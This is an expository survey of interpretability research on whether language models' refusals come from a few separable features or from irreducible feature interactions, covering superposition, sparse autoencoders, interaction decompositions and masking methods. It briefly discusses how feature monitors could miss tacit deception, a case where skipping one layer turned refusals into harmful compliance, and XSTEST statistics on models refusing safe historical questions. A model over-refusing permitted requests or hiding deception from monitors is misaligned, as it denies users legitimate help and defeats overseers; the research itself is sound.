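# Whether safety-relevant behaviors in language models come from a few separable features or from interactions among many

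## The two hypotheses and the tools behind them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train these models to decline dangerous requests, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the computations inside the network that produce such behavior. They usually split the network's internal activity into features, such as "mentions a weapon" or "asks for instructions", and add up what each feature contributes. Researchers disagree about how much of a behavior like refusal such a sum can explain.

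A language model should decline the request "How do I make a bomb?" but answer a question about who built the first atomic bomb, though both concern bombs. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTEST*, test such contrasts with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that differ from them by a few words ("kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person"). One group of 25 safe prompts asks about historical events. Llama 2, a chat model of that year, fully refused eight of the 25 with its original system prompt and one without it, while GPT-4 refused none. Röttger and colleagues attribute such false refusals to oversensitivity to particular words. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses a finer scale, with 300 requests on ten sensitive topics at five levels of harm, so the right answer changes within a topic as the requests go from plainly educational to plainly harmful.

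Whether a language model refuses a request might depend on a single internal "refuse" feature, or on how the request's subject, intent and context combine. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the second possibility. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with a mixture of bleach and ammonia, which gives off toxic gas, but it will write one for either substance alone. Adding up the danger of each ingredient by itself would not predict this refusal.

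### Activations, layers and the residual stream

The network first turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which reads it and adds its own output to it. The residual stream is this running total, and an activation is its value at one layer and one token.

Each layer of a transformer, the design that today's language models share, has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so that the numbers at the word "bomb" can affect the numbers at the end of the request, where the reply begins. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works within one position. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers and applies a nonlinear function, such as a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Both parts only add to the numbers at each position, called the residual stream, so whatever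 an early layer adds stays there until a later one adds something that cancels it.

Few neurons in language models seem to stand for just one feature, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions (the numbers in the list). *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small networks that had to compress many artificial features into a short list of numbers and then recover them. When most features were absent from most inputs, the networks stored the extra features along overlapping directions (lines in the space of possible activations).

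Features whose directions overlap can interfere with each other. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with three features in two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, a readout along its direction gives 1 and readouts along the other two give −½ each. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so recovery is exact. If all three are present at equal strength, their directions cancel to zero, and no decoder can distinguish "all present" from "none present". So what can be read about one feature depends on which others are present, even before the model computes anything with them.

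### The linear representation hypothesis

Behind most feature-finding methods stands the claim that an activation x is approximately a weighted sum,

x ≈ f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + … + fₘaₘ,

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i on the current input and aᵢ is its direction. This is the linear representation hypothesis. It concerns storage only. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the text, and only the step from features to activation is linear. "This is a request for weapon instructions" may take ten layers to work out and still end up as a single direction.

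Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that earlier work had often treated as one. Linear representation is the formula above. Linear accessibility adds that a weighted sum of the activation's numbers recovers each feature's strength, which requires far more dimensions. If at most k of m features are present at once, a nonlinear decoder can recover them all from an activation whose number of dimensions grows like k·log(m/k). With linear readouts, on the order of k²·log m dimensions suffice, and Garg and colleagues prove that this is close to the minimum. Either way, the number of features can be exponential in the number of dimensions, which supports superposition. But a linear probe, a small classifier that uses only a weighted sum, may fail on a feature that the model does represent. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*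 (2026) reserves the term non-linear superposition for features that some decoder can recover but no linear one can.

"Linear" is also ambiguous. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, an author of the toy-model paper, acknowledged that its definition had combined the idea that each feature is one-dimensional with the idea that features add and scale. He regards the second idea as the one that matters. He was responding to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), which presents evidence that models represent days of the week and months of the year as circles, each of which needs two dimensions. A circle can still add to other features, so this evidence contradicts only the first idea. Relations between features are a harder problem, because the vectors for "dog", "bites" and "man" have the same sum whether the dog or the man did the biting. *Relational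 Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) considers how a network could track such relations and how its methods for doing so would affect the search for features.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations are sums of unknown directions, one can try to learn the directions from data. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on activations from the model under study. With x for the activation, it computes

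z = ReLU(Ux + b), x̂ = Dz + c.

The encoder (U and b) turns x into a long list z. Each entry of z is the strength of one latent, and each latent has its own direction, a column of the dictionary D. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's strength and adds the results to a fixed offset c to get the reconstruction x̂. The difference x − x̂ is the reconstruction error. Training minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on active latents, so only a few latents are nonzero for any one token.

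A toy version has two dimensions and three latents. The directions are (1, 0) for "weapon", (0, 1) for "asks for instructions" and (0.6, −0.8) for "historical context". The encoder uses the same directions, with biases of −0.1, −0.1 and −0.5, and c is zero. For the activation x = (2, 1), the calculation is as follows.

| Latent | Readout along its direction | After the bias | Strength after ReLU | Contribution to the sum |
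|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | (1.9, 0) |
| Asks for instructions | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | (0, 0.9) |
| Historical context | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The reconstruction is (1.9, 0.9) and the error is (0.1, 0.1). The 0.4 in the last row is interference. It comes entirely from the overlap between the "historical context" direction and the other two, and the bias removes it. The bias also lowers each of the two latents that should be active by 0.1.

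Real dictionaries are far larger. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on every layer of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Each SAE has about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, of which about 80 or 160 are active on an average token. The SAEs use JumpReLU, which sets a latent to zero below a learned threshold and leaves it unchanged above, so active latents are not reduced as they were in the toy example. Some error still remains, and its size is a separate research question.

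This training doesn't assign meanings to latents, so researchers label each one afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is most active. A latent is therefore a candidate for a feature, and the evidence that it is one may be thin. Shi and colleagues report that, in a control experiment, SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

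Another weakness matters more for the question of sums against combinations. The sparsity penalty is lower when one latent represents a frequent combination than when two do. Lewis Smith, in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), gives the example of a model that represents colored shapes with three color features and three shape features. A wide enough SAE may learn nine latents, one for each colored shape, instead of the six features that the model uses. An analyst who found a "red triangle" latent driving some behavior would report a single feature, while an analyst with the six-latent dictionary would report a combination of two. Any count of interactions therefore depends on the set of features used.

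### The sparse-feature hypothesis and its rival

Under the strongest version of the sparse-feature hypothesis that the evidence allows, a model does have to combine subject, intent and context, but it does so early and writes the result into the residual stream as one direction or a handful. Each direction then adds to the behavior independently of the others, and the same few directions serve for many prompts. The general picture comes from Elhage and colleagues, who describe a network as a noisy simulation of a much larger one with a separate neuron for every feature. For refusal, the best-known support is a 2024 result by Arditi and colleagues, which *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) summarizes as a single direction that is both necessary and sufficient for refusal across models.

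The path that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku for "How do I make a bomb?" fits this picture fairly well. Features for bombs combine with the word "make" to activate "making a bomb" features, which activate features for dangerous weapon requests. Those combine with features for a user's request to an assistant to activate general "harmful request" and refusal features. The path therefore involves several combinations but ends in a cluster of features whose activity favors a refusal. However, the tracing method uses a substitute network that only approximates the original, and it gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

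The rival hypothesis is that the combinations never reduce to a few separable features. On this view, the effect of a "weapon" feature on refusal depends on what else is active, all the way to the output, and no reasonable choice of features removes that dependence. Measuring features one at a time would then give a wrong estimate of their combined effect. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, argue for this view of refusal on the ground that weighted sums of individual features miss both interactions and redundancy, where one feature can take over from another. Some users of SAEs concede the general point. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), which uses SAEs to measure superposition, lists as a limitation that the sparse linear picture fails for networks whose features interact in ways no sum reproduces.

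Lindsey and colleagues also found several dozen features that consistently influence refusals and fall into loose groups by meaning. They take this as a sign that refusal involves something more complicated than a single linear classifier. The finding is evidence against a single refusal direction, but it doesn't rule out that the features' effects simply add up, since the effects of several dozen features can do so as well as those of two.

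Smith goes further than the rival hypothesis by questioning whether the relevant features exist at all. A chess program may prefer one move to another as a result of a long search, without any internal variable that represents the reason. He calls such knowledge tacit. If a model's goals or deceptiveness were tacit in this sense, a dictionary would have no features to list for them, either individually or in pairs.

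Features can appear to interact when their effects simply add. Suppose a later layer adds 1 for "weapon", 1 for "asks for instructions" and −1 for "historical context", and the model refuses when the total exceeds 1.5. The model refuses the request for bomb-making instructions, which scores 2, but answers a request for a recipe, which scores 1, and the historical question about the atomic bomb, which scores 0. Refusal requires both "weapon" and "asks for instructions", but the score is still a sum, with a cutoff applied at the end. The features would interact in the score if, for instance, "weapon" added 2 when the user asks for instructions and nothing otherwise. A list of refused and answered prompts will often fit both accounts, so experiments have to measure graded quantities or intervene inside the model.

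Four properties tend to appear together in this debate, but none guarantees the others. Sparse can mean that few features are active on a given input, which an SAE enforces by design, or that few features are responsible for a given behavior, which researchers have to discover. Linear describes how a model stores features. Attention and neurons can still multiply or threshold linearly stored features, so the linear representation hypothesis could be entirely true even if refusal depended on products of features. Low-order means that the behavior depends on features singly or in small groups. If a thousand features each add a little to a behavior, it is low-order but not sparse, and the reverse is true of a behavior that depends on the product of five features. Interpretable means that a person can say what a feature stands for. Smith's example of an uninterpretable feature is the counter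 in a program's loop, which does a simple job but corresponds to nothing in the input or output.

### Why the answer matters for safety

Developers would like to monitor a few features and raise an alarm when "harmful request" or "deception" becomes active, or to switch off the features behind an unwanted behavior. Both plans work only if the behavior depends on those features, and detecting a feature with a probe is limited evidence that it does. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from "some decoder can detect it" to "the account predicts what happens in cases it was not fitted to", and a successful probe supports only the lower ones.

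In *SafeDepth* (2026), linear probes could read harmful intent from a model's intermediate layers, yet skipping a single later layer turned a safe refusal into harmful compliance in six combinations of prompt and layer. Six cases show that this can happen but are too few to estimate how often. They are consistent with a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues, reported in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, with harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and refusal downstream of it. A safety failure could then occur because the model's recognition of harm is damaged, which calls for more or better safety data, or because the model recognizes harm but fails to act on it, which calls for a repair to the later step. Refusal rates alone cannot distinguish the two.

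The most ambitious plan is to list every feature of a model and check that each is harmless. Smith argues that this requires the strong form of the hypothesis, in which every representation is explicit and has a meaning people can understand, whereas searching for individual examples of worrying behavior requires a much weaker assumption. Rare features are one obstacle. Olah noted that an SAE with 13 million features had latents for some San Francisco neighborhoods, while Claude could answer questions about individual street corners there. This suggested to him that at least a hundred times as many features had yet to be found. Interactions would be another obstacle, because a dictionary of 16,000 latents contains about 128 million pairs, and checking the latents one at a time could approve "bleach" and "ammonia" separately but miss the danger of combining them.

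## What "additive" and "irreducible" mean in mathematics

An output, such as a model's tendency to refuse, might depend on n features, including "bleach" and "ammonia", each either present in the input or absent from it. There are 2ⁿ combinations of present and absent features, so the output is a list of 2ⁿ numbers, one for each combination. One can always rewrite this list as a constant, plus an amount for each single feature, each pair, each triple and so on up to all n. If the amounts for pairs and larger groups are all zero, the output is additive. Otherwise it contains interactions. Their size depends on the starting point from which one measures a feature's effect, and two starting points are common.

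### Effects measured from an empty input

The Möbius form starts from an input in which every feature is absent. Suppose there are two features, and the output is α with neither present, β with only the first, γ with only the second and δ with both. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) gives the terms as α for the constant, β − α and γ − α for the single features, and δ − β − γ + α for the pair. If the two effects simply added, the output with both features would be β + γ − α. The interaction is the actual output minus this prediction. For a model that refuses only when bleach and ammonia both appear (α = β = γ = 0 and δ = 1), the single effects are zero and the interaction is 1.

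With more features, the term for a set S is

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) g(T), summed over all subsets T of S,

where g(T) is the output when exactly the features in T are present, and |S| is the number of features in S. Adding the terms for S and all its subsets gives back g(S).

*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas et al., 2024) applies this form to a sentiment classifier's score for the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", with each word as a feature. "Never" and "fails" each have a strongly negative term, and the pair has a strongly positive one. All the terms add up to +0.98. Masking "never" removes every term that contains it, and the score drops to −0.96.

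Shapley values, a popular way to score individual features, obscure this structure because they divide each interaction equally among its members. Bleach and ammonia would get ½ each. They would get the same scores in a model where each chemical independently added ½ to the output, so you cannot tell from the scores whether the two interact.

### Effects averaged over all inputs

The Fourier form measures a feature's effect as an average over all combinations of the others. It codes each feature as +1 when present and −1 when absent. For two features s and t coded this way,

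g = c₀ + c₁s + c₂t + c₁₂st.

O'Donnell (2021) proves, in a textbook on functions of yes-or-no inputs, that every output has exactly one such expansion, with one coefficient for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of the n features. If the features occur independently and each is present half the time, the terms are uncorrelated. The variance of the output is then the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant, so each order contributes a definite share.

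A model that refuses only when both features are present computes their logical AND, and its expansion is

g = ¼ + ¼s + ¼t + ¼st.

The function 1/4 + s/4 + t/4 + st/4 equals 1 when the features s and t are both +1, and 0 otherwise. If s and t are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, the variance is the sum of the squared coefficients of s, t and st. Each square is 1/16, so the variance is 3/16. The s and t terms each involve a single feature and together contribute 2/16, so the first-order share of the variance is two thirds.

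The AND of k features is the product (1 + s₁)/2 × (1 + s₂)/2 × … × (1 + sₖ)/2. Multiplying it out gives one term for each of the 2ᵏ sets of features, all with the coefficient 1/2ᵏ. Excluding the constant, there are 2ᵏ − 1 terms, of which k are first-order. The first-order share is therefore k/(2ᵏ − 1), which is 67% for two features, 43% for three, 16% for five and 1% for ten.

A sum that accounts for a low share of the variance can still be useful for deciding when to refuse. For five features, the first-order part of the expansion is (1 + s₁ + … + s₅)/32. It equals 6/32 when all five features are present and at most 4/32 when any is missing. A cutoff at 5/32 therefore classifies all 32 combinations correctly, although the sum accounts for only 16% of the variance. Researchers could describe this same model as fully additive if they report accuracy, or as mostly interactive if they report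 variance.

Exclusive or (XOR) is 1 when exactly one of two features is present. Its expansion, ½ − ½st, has no term in s or t alone, so its first-order share is zero. Applying a cutoff to a weighted sum of the features can't reproduce XOR either. The sum would have to exceed the cutoff when either feature is present alone and stay at or below it when neither or both are present. If the sum is 0 when neither is present, the cutoff must be at least 0. Each feature alone must score above the cutoff, so both together score more than twice the cutoff, which puts them above it too. A model's mistakes about refusal have the form of XOR, since the model is wrong when it refuses a harmless request or answers a harmful one.

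Testing pairs of features may not be enough either. O'Donnell gives the example of a majority vote of three features, where three quarters of the variance is first-order, none is second-order and one quarter is third-order. Researchers who tested every pair and found no interactions might mistake the remaining quarter for noise.

Papers also differ in the denominator they use for "fraction explained." *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) divides the squared error of an approximation by the variance of the output, while Kang and colleagues divide it by the output's total squared size. The two formulas agree if the output averages zero, and Kang and colleagues generally ensure that it does. For the two-feature AND coded as 0 and 1, the first-order fit would score 75% under the second formula instead of 67%.

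### Why one function has several decompositions

AND is pure interaction in the Möbius form, but two-thirds of its variance is additive in the Fourier form. Both descriptions are correct because they use different baselines. The Möbius form starts from an otherwise empty request, where adding bleach changes nothing, while the Fourier form averages over requests with and without ammonia, where adding bleach raises the refusal rate from zero to one half.

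*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) shows that if a model has a constant, two single-feature effects and a pair effect, an analyst can move amounts between these parts without changing any prediction, and the resulting versions seem to contradict each other. The usual remedy is functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), which generalizes the Fourier form to other kinds of input. As *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) explains, it requires every effect to average zero and to be uncorrelated with the others, which leaves only one decomposition. An interaction is then the variance that single-feature effects cannot explain, which is the most useful meaning of "irreducible". AND and OR have the same interaction except for its sign, and both are XOR with single-feature effects added.

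The same output can also have few terms in one form and many in the other. An AND of ten features has one term in the Möbius form and 1,024 in the Fourier form. An XOR of ten features (1 when an odd number are present) has one Fourier term besides the constant, but 1,023 Möbius terms. Kang and colleagues count Möbius terms and Butler and colleagues count Fourier terms, so their counts of important interactions aren't comparable. The highest interaction order is the same in both forms.

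Computing either form requires running the model with every combination of features, which takes about a million runs for 20 features. Studies with more features have to assume that most terms are close to zero and search for the others.

### The scale of the output

A model's internal scores become probabilities only at the end of the computation. For a yes-or-no outcome such as refusal, the score is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of refusing. Suppose the log-odds are −6 + 4a + 4b, where a and b represent two features, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent. The table shows this model on three scales. The last column assumes that the features are independent and that each is present half the time.

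| Output measured | Neither | Only a | Only b | Both | Möbius interaction | First-order share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of refusal | −6 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| Probability of refusal | 0.002 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 79% |
| Refusal more likely than not | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 67% |

The third row is the earlier case of a score with a cutoff at the end, and the second is a softer version of it. A good argument for log-odds is that a language model's last step before the probabilities is a weighted sum of the final activation, so contributions that add inside the model still add in log-odds. But users experience probabilities and decisions. Butler and colleagues choose the scale by task, using the logit (the score before conversion to a probability) for classification and perplexity for generated text. Perplexity grows exponentially as the average log-probability of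 the text's tokens falls, so effects that add on the log scale multiply in perplexity.

Some interactions can't be removed by any increasing rescaling of the output. If a feature raises the output when a second feature is absent and lowers it when the second is present, every increasing function preserves that reversal because it preserves the order of the values. XOR is the extreme case. But if each of two features pushes the output in the same direction whether or not the other is present, some increasing rescaling makes their effects add exactly. This may well be true of a model's refusal to advertise a mixture of bleach and ammonia, if each chemical alone makes the model slightly more likely to refuse. A reversal is therefore stronger evidence of an irreducible interaction than a combined effect that is larger than expected.

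### The choice of dictionary

Adding a third feature, "bleach and ammonia together", turns the AND from a second-order interaction into a single feature's effect, without any change to the model. Smith's "red triangle" latent, described earlier, does the same for colored shapes.

If this move is repeated for every combination, every output becomes additive. O'Donnell derives the Fourier expansion from such a sum, which has one indicator for each of the 2ⁿ combinations, with only one active on any input. A claim that some dictionary makes refusal additive is therefore trivial unless it limits the dictionary's size. With 1,000 basic features, there are 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. A dictionary can include latents for some of them, presumably those that are frequent in its training data. The additive account will then seem accurate on common combinations but may fail on rare ones.

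### The data on which one measures

The interaction between two features cannot be measured if they always occur together. The formula δ − β − γ + α requires the output with each feature alone, and the data contain no such cases. The whole effect could be due to the first feature, the second or the pair, and each explanation fits the data perfectly. The interaction also cannot be measured if the features never occur together, because XOR then equals a + b throughout the data and AND is always zero. A model might have learned to refuse requests for mixtures of bleach and ammonia, but a study of ordinary text that never mentions the two together would miss this interaction.

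The first-order share depends on how often features occur, even when they are independent. If each of two independent features is present with probability p, the first-order share of their AND is 2p/(1 + p). O'Donnell works through the case p = 1/3, where the share is one half. The share for AND grows with p, while the share for XOR shrinks as p rises from 0 to 1/2.

| Each feature present in | First-order share of AND | First-order share of XOR |
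|---|---|---|
| 50% of inputs | 67% | 0% |
| 33% of inputs | 50% | 20% |
| 10% of inputs | 18% | 78% |
| 1% of inputs | 2% | 98% |

Rare features seldom coincide, so adding them gives nearly the same result as XOR. AND is true only when both are present, and knowing whether one is present barely helps predict that. The bottom row is the realistic case for sparse dictionaries, where an average latent is active on about 1% of tokens or fewer. On natural text, then, AND can be almost entirely interactive, even though the textbook calculation makes it two-thirds additive. XOR, which is purely interactive in the textbook calculation, can look like a sum.

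In practice features are also correlated. Part of the variance then belongs jointly to several terms, and the shares may not add up to the whole. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* describes a weighted version of functional ANOVA that averages over the actual distribution of the data instead of weighting all combinations equally. Masking experiments avoid the problem by removing words at random. Butler and colleagues draw their masks uniformly, so each word's presence is independent of the others' and the shares are well defined. However, these shares describe the model's response to texts with about half their words missing.

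### Which properties survive a change of coordinates

Features inside a model raise a further difficulty because an activation is a list of numbers, and a different list could hold the same information. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) consider two models that give identical output scores on all inputs, where each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final activation plus a constant. They prove that, under mild conditions (roughly, that neither model has unused dimensions in its final activation), an invertible affine map relates the two models' final activations. An affine map replaces each number with a weighted sum of all the numbers plus a constant, so it can rotate, stretch, shear and shift the activation space. The models' behavior therefore gives no reason to prefer one set of coordinates over the other.

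Lee and Kondor conclude that a family of probes should be stable under affine maps, meaning that if one probe in the family can read something from the activations, some probe in the family can still read it after an affine change of coordinates. Probes should also be simple, so that a success reflects the activations and not the probe's own ability to learn. Lee and Kondor express simplicity by requiring a finite-dimensional linear family, in which every probe is a weighted sum of the same finite list of continuous functions. They prove that, apart from the trivial family containing only zero, the only families that meet both conditions consist of all polynomials up to some fixed degree. Degree one gives linear probes, and degree two adds all squares and pairwise products of the activation values.

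Two examples show why so few families qualify. Suppose the family contains only weighted sums of squares, such as x₁² and x₂². Replacing x₁ by x₁ + x₂ produces the product 2x₁x₂, and replacing it by x₁ + 1 produces 2x₁ + 1, so the family must grow to include every polynomial of degree two or less. A family built from a ReLU or a sine wave never stops growing, because shifting and stretching the curve keeps producing new functions, and no finite list can reproduce them all.

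Degree and order are the same for on/off features, because squaring 0 or 1 leaves it unchanged, but they can differ for features with graded strengths. For example, the product x₁x₂ is an interaction of order two, but with u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂ it equals (u² − v²)/4. In these coordinates the variables contribute independently, so there is no interaction, but the degree is still two. No affine change of coordinates can turn the product into a weighted sum. Whether a linear probe can reproduce a quantity therefore depends only on the representation, while whether two features interact also depends on the choice of features.

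The same distinction applies to attempts to keep probes small. For an activation of 1,000 numbers, a polynomial of degree two has 501,501 coefficients. One way to economize is to keep only a few of the terms. Another is to limit the tensor rank. A degree-two probe of rank R is a sum of R products, each of the form

(weighted sum of the activation) × (another weighted sum of the activation).

Lee and Kondor prove that a linear change of coordinates preserves a limit on the rank but does not, in general, keep the number of terms small. The product x₁x₂ has one term and rank one. After a typical change of coordinates, it can have as many as 500,500 terms, but it is still the product of two weighted sums of the new coordinates, so its rank is still one. In their test with 64 dimensions, a probe restricted to its 50 largest terms failed after such a change.

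A claim that interactions are sparse therefore has to specify what is interacting. We can say that a model's answer depends on few interactions among the words of a prompt, because the words are the same for everyone who studies the model. Counting interactions among neurons can also be justified, because the network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. The residual stream has no obvious units, so a count of interactions there holds only for the dictionary of one SAE. Low rank is a better way to express "a few interactions" when the choice of directions is in doubt.

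The theorem has two important limits. Lee and Kondor prove the affine relation only for the final readout, and note that the middle layers, where most safety probes operate, may have weaker or richer symmetries that would permit other probes. The result also depends partly on requiring the probes to form a linear family, which must contain the sum of any two of its members. Small neural networks of a fixed size are stable under affine maps, because their first layer can absorb the change, but the sum of two such networks is generally a larger network. The theorem therefore doesn't cover them, and it gives no reason to think they make worse probes.

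### Synergy in information theory

Researchers often call interactions "synergy", a word with a separate technical meaning. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, complain that AI researchers use it for interaction effects between attention heads, for circuits that span several layers and for superposition. *Distributing Synergy Functions* uses it for Möbius terms, and Butler and colleagues call training examples synergistic if their combined value exceeds the sum of their separate values. Riedl and Rosas would reserve the word for a quantity in partial information decomposition, a framework Williams and Beer introduced in 2010.

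The framework concerns the information, in bits, that two sources X₁ and X₂ carry about a target Y. It divides this information into redundancy (what either source provides by itself), unique information (what only one of them provides) and synergy (what only the two together provide). Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, illustrate synergy with an encrypted letter and a second letter that explains how to decrypt it. Neither conveys anything of the message alone. With I for mutual information, the definitions require that

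I(X₁; Y) = redundancy + unique₁

I(X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergy.

These three equations have four unknowns, so solving them requires another rule, usually a definition of redundancy. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 proposals and report no consensus, partly because some of the properties people want from such a rule contradict each other. A simple choice is to set redundancy to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y), which Riedl and Rosas note is in general an upper bound on redundancy. If redundancy also cannot be negative, synergy must lie within a range, which the next table gives for two independent features, each present half the time.

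| Output | Möbius interaction | First-order share | Synergy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, a + b | 0 | 100% | 0.5 to 1 |
| AND | 1 | 67% | 0.19 to 0.5 |
| OR | −1 | 67% | 0.19 to 0.5 |
| XOR | −2 | 0% | 1 |

The plain sum has no interaction under any definition used so far, but it has at least half a bit of synergy, and more than AND has when redundancy is measured by the same rule. Someone who knows only that a is present can't tell whether the sum is 1 or 2. Knowing both a and b determines the sum, but knowing b alone does not. AND and OR have the same synergy, even though their interactions have opposite signs.

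The mismatch arises because information measures don't depend on the target's numerical values. In nearly all versions of the framework, renaming those values from 0, 1 and 2 to A, B and C doesn't change the result, even though letters can't be added. This is an advantage when the choice of scale is arbitrary. The log-odds and the probabilities in the earlier example have exactly the same synergy, because each log-odds value corresponds to one probability. But it makes synergy the wrong measure of whether a sum of feature effects reproduces an output. Two attention heads can have high synergy even if their contributions simply add.

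### What a claim of irreducibility has to specify

The statement "refusal depends irreducibly on combinations of features" is too vague to be true or false. A testable version must specify the features and limit the number of latents in the dictionary, because a dictionary with a latent for each combination would make the claim false by construction. It must also specify the output and its scale, and the inputs on which researchers measured it, including how often the features occur and whether they occur separately. Finally, it must specify which sums count as additive (only weighted sums, or sums of any function of each individual feature) and how researchers measure the fit, since an additive model can explain 16% of the variance and still get 100% of the decisions right.

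For example, researchers might test a model on requests that contain every combination of 20 named features equally often. They might find that the best sum of single-feature effects accounts for 60% of the variance in the log-odds of refusal, and that adding all pairs raises this to 90%. The remaining 10% would be irreducible to order two for those features, that scale and those requests. The claim of irreducibility would be stronger if some of the interactions were reversals, which no change of scale can remove. It would be stronger still if no dictionary of similar size let a sum of single-feature effects account for much more of the variance, but researchers can rarely establish this because they would have to rule out dictionaries that nobody has trained.

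## Masking experiments: how outputs depend on combinations of words and components

Researchers can measure how a model's output depends on combinations of words by replacing some of the words with placeholder tokens and running the model again. "How do I make a bomb?" has six words, so there are 64 ways to choose which words to hide. For each version, the researchers record one number, such as the log-odds of refusal. They then fit a function that predicts this number from which words were present. A weighted sum with one term per word may be enough, or the function may also need terms for pairs and larger groups of words.

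These studies score a fit by its faithfulness, the share of the output's variance it predicts on new masked versions. If the masks are random and the fit is a plain sum, faithfulness estimates the first-order share defined earlier.

### Searching for interactions in long prompts

A prompt of 100 words has about 75 million groups of five words, too many to test one by one. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) avoid listing them by assuming that only a few terms of the Fourier expansion are large and that each of these involves few words.

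SPEX (Spectral Explainer) hides words in structured batches. The outputs from one batch yield 256 totals, each the sum of many terms that belong to different groups of words. Since few terms are large, many totals contain only one large term, but the total alone isn't enough to tell which group that term belongs to. Kang and colleagues therefore repeat the batch with certain words switched between hidden and shown. A switch flips a term's sign if it affects an odd number of the term's words, so the pattern of signs over several repeats identifies the group. The small terms in each total act as noise, so the switches follow an error-correcting code like those that protect digital messages. Once a term is identified, subtracting it from the other totals can isolate further terms. Kang and colleagues' settings suit groups of up to about five words and take between 16,000 and 43,000 runs of the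 model per prompt.

ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs for the same faithfulness. Butler and colleagues hide words at random and fit gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. Each tree asks a series of questions about which words are present, and each new tree corrects the error that the earlier ones left. The Fourier terms of a tree follow exactly from its branches. If P is the expansion of the branch where a word is present and A that of the branch where it is absent, the whole tree has the expansion

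(P + A)/2 + s(P − A)/2,

where s is +1 when the word is present and −1 when it is absent. For a tree that gives 1 only when two words are both present, P is ½ + ½t and A is 0. The result is ¼ + ¼s + ¼t + ¼st, the familiar expansion of AND.

Trees work well when strong interactions come with strong lower-order terms. To check whether they do, Butler and colleagues took each group among the strongest terms, dropped one member at a time, and counted how often the smaller group was also among the strongest. The rate was above 80% in small samples of movie reviews and captioned images. This is limited evidence for simple structure, because the rate could be high for a nearly additive model or for one full of ANDs. A single-word term passes the check whenever the constant is among the strongest terms, and a pure AND passes perfectly because all its Fourier terms are equally large. Butler and colleagues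 also found in simulations that trees do badly on interactions without lower-order terms, so ProxySPEX might miss an XOR among several words.

### How much of the output a sum predicts

Kang and colleagues tested three tasks. DistilBERT, a small text classifier, judged whether movie reviews were positive. Llama-3.2-3B answered HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions, which require counting or arithmetic on a paragraph. For the two question-answering tasks, the output was the average log-probability of the answer Llama had given to the full prompt. The table shows the faithfulness of three kinds of fit for selected input lengths.

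| Task | Length of input | Single effects only | With all pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Movie reviews | 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Movie reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | too many pairs | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | too many pairs | 0.63 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
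| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | too many pairs | 0.55 |

The additive share depends heavily on the task, ranging from 29% to 84%. Short reviews are mostly additive. Short HotpotQA inputs are mostly interactive, but the interactions are largely within small groups. Faithfulness rises from 0.38 to 0.63 when pairs are included, 0.77 with triples and 0.84 with groups of four. That makes sense for questions whose answers combine a few sentences. The choice of scale doesn't explain these interactions, since separate contributions are most likely to add on the log-probability scale.

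For the longest inputs, SPEX leaves 29% to 45% of the variance unexplained. The remainder could come from larger groups, many weak terms, or errors in the estimates, and these experiments can't separate the three.

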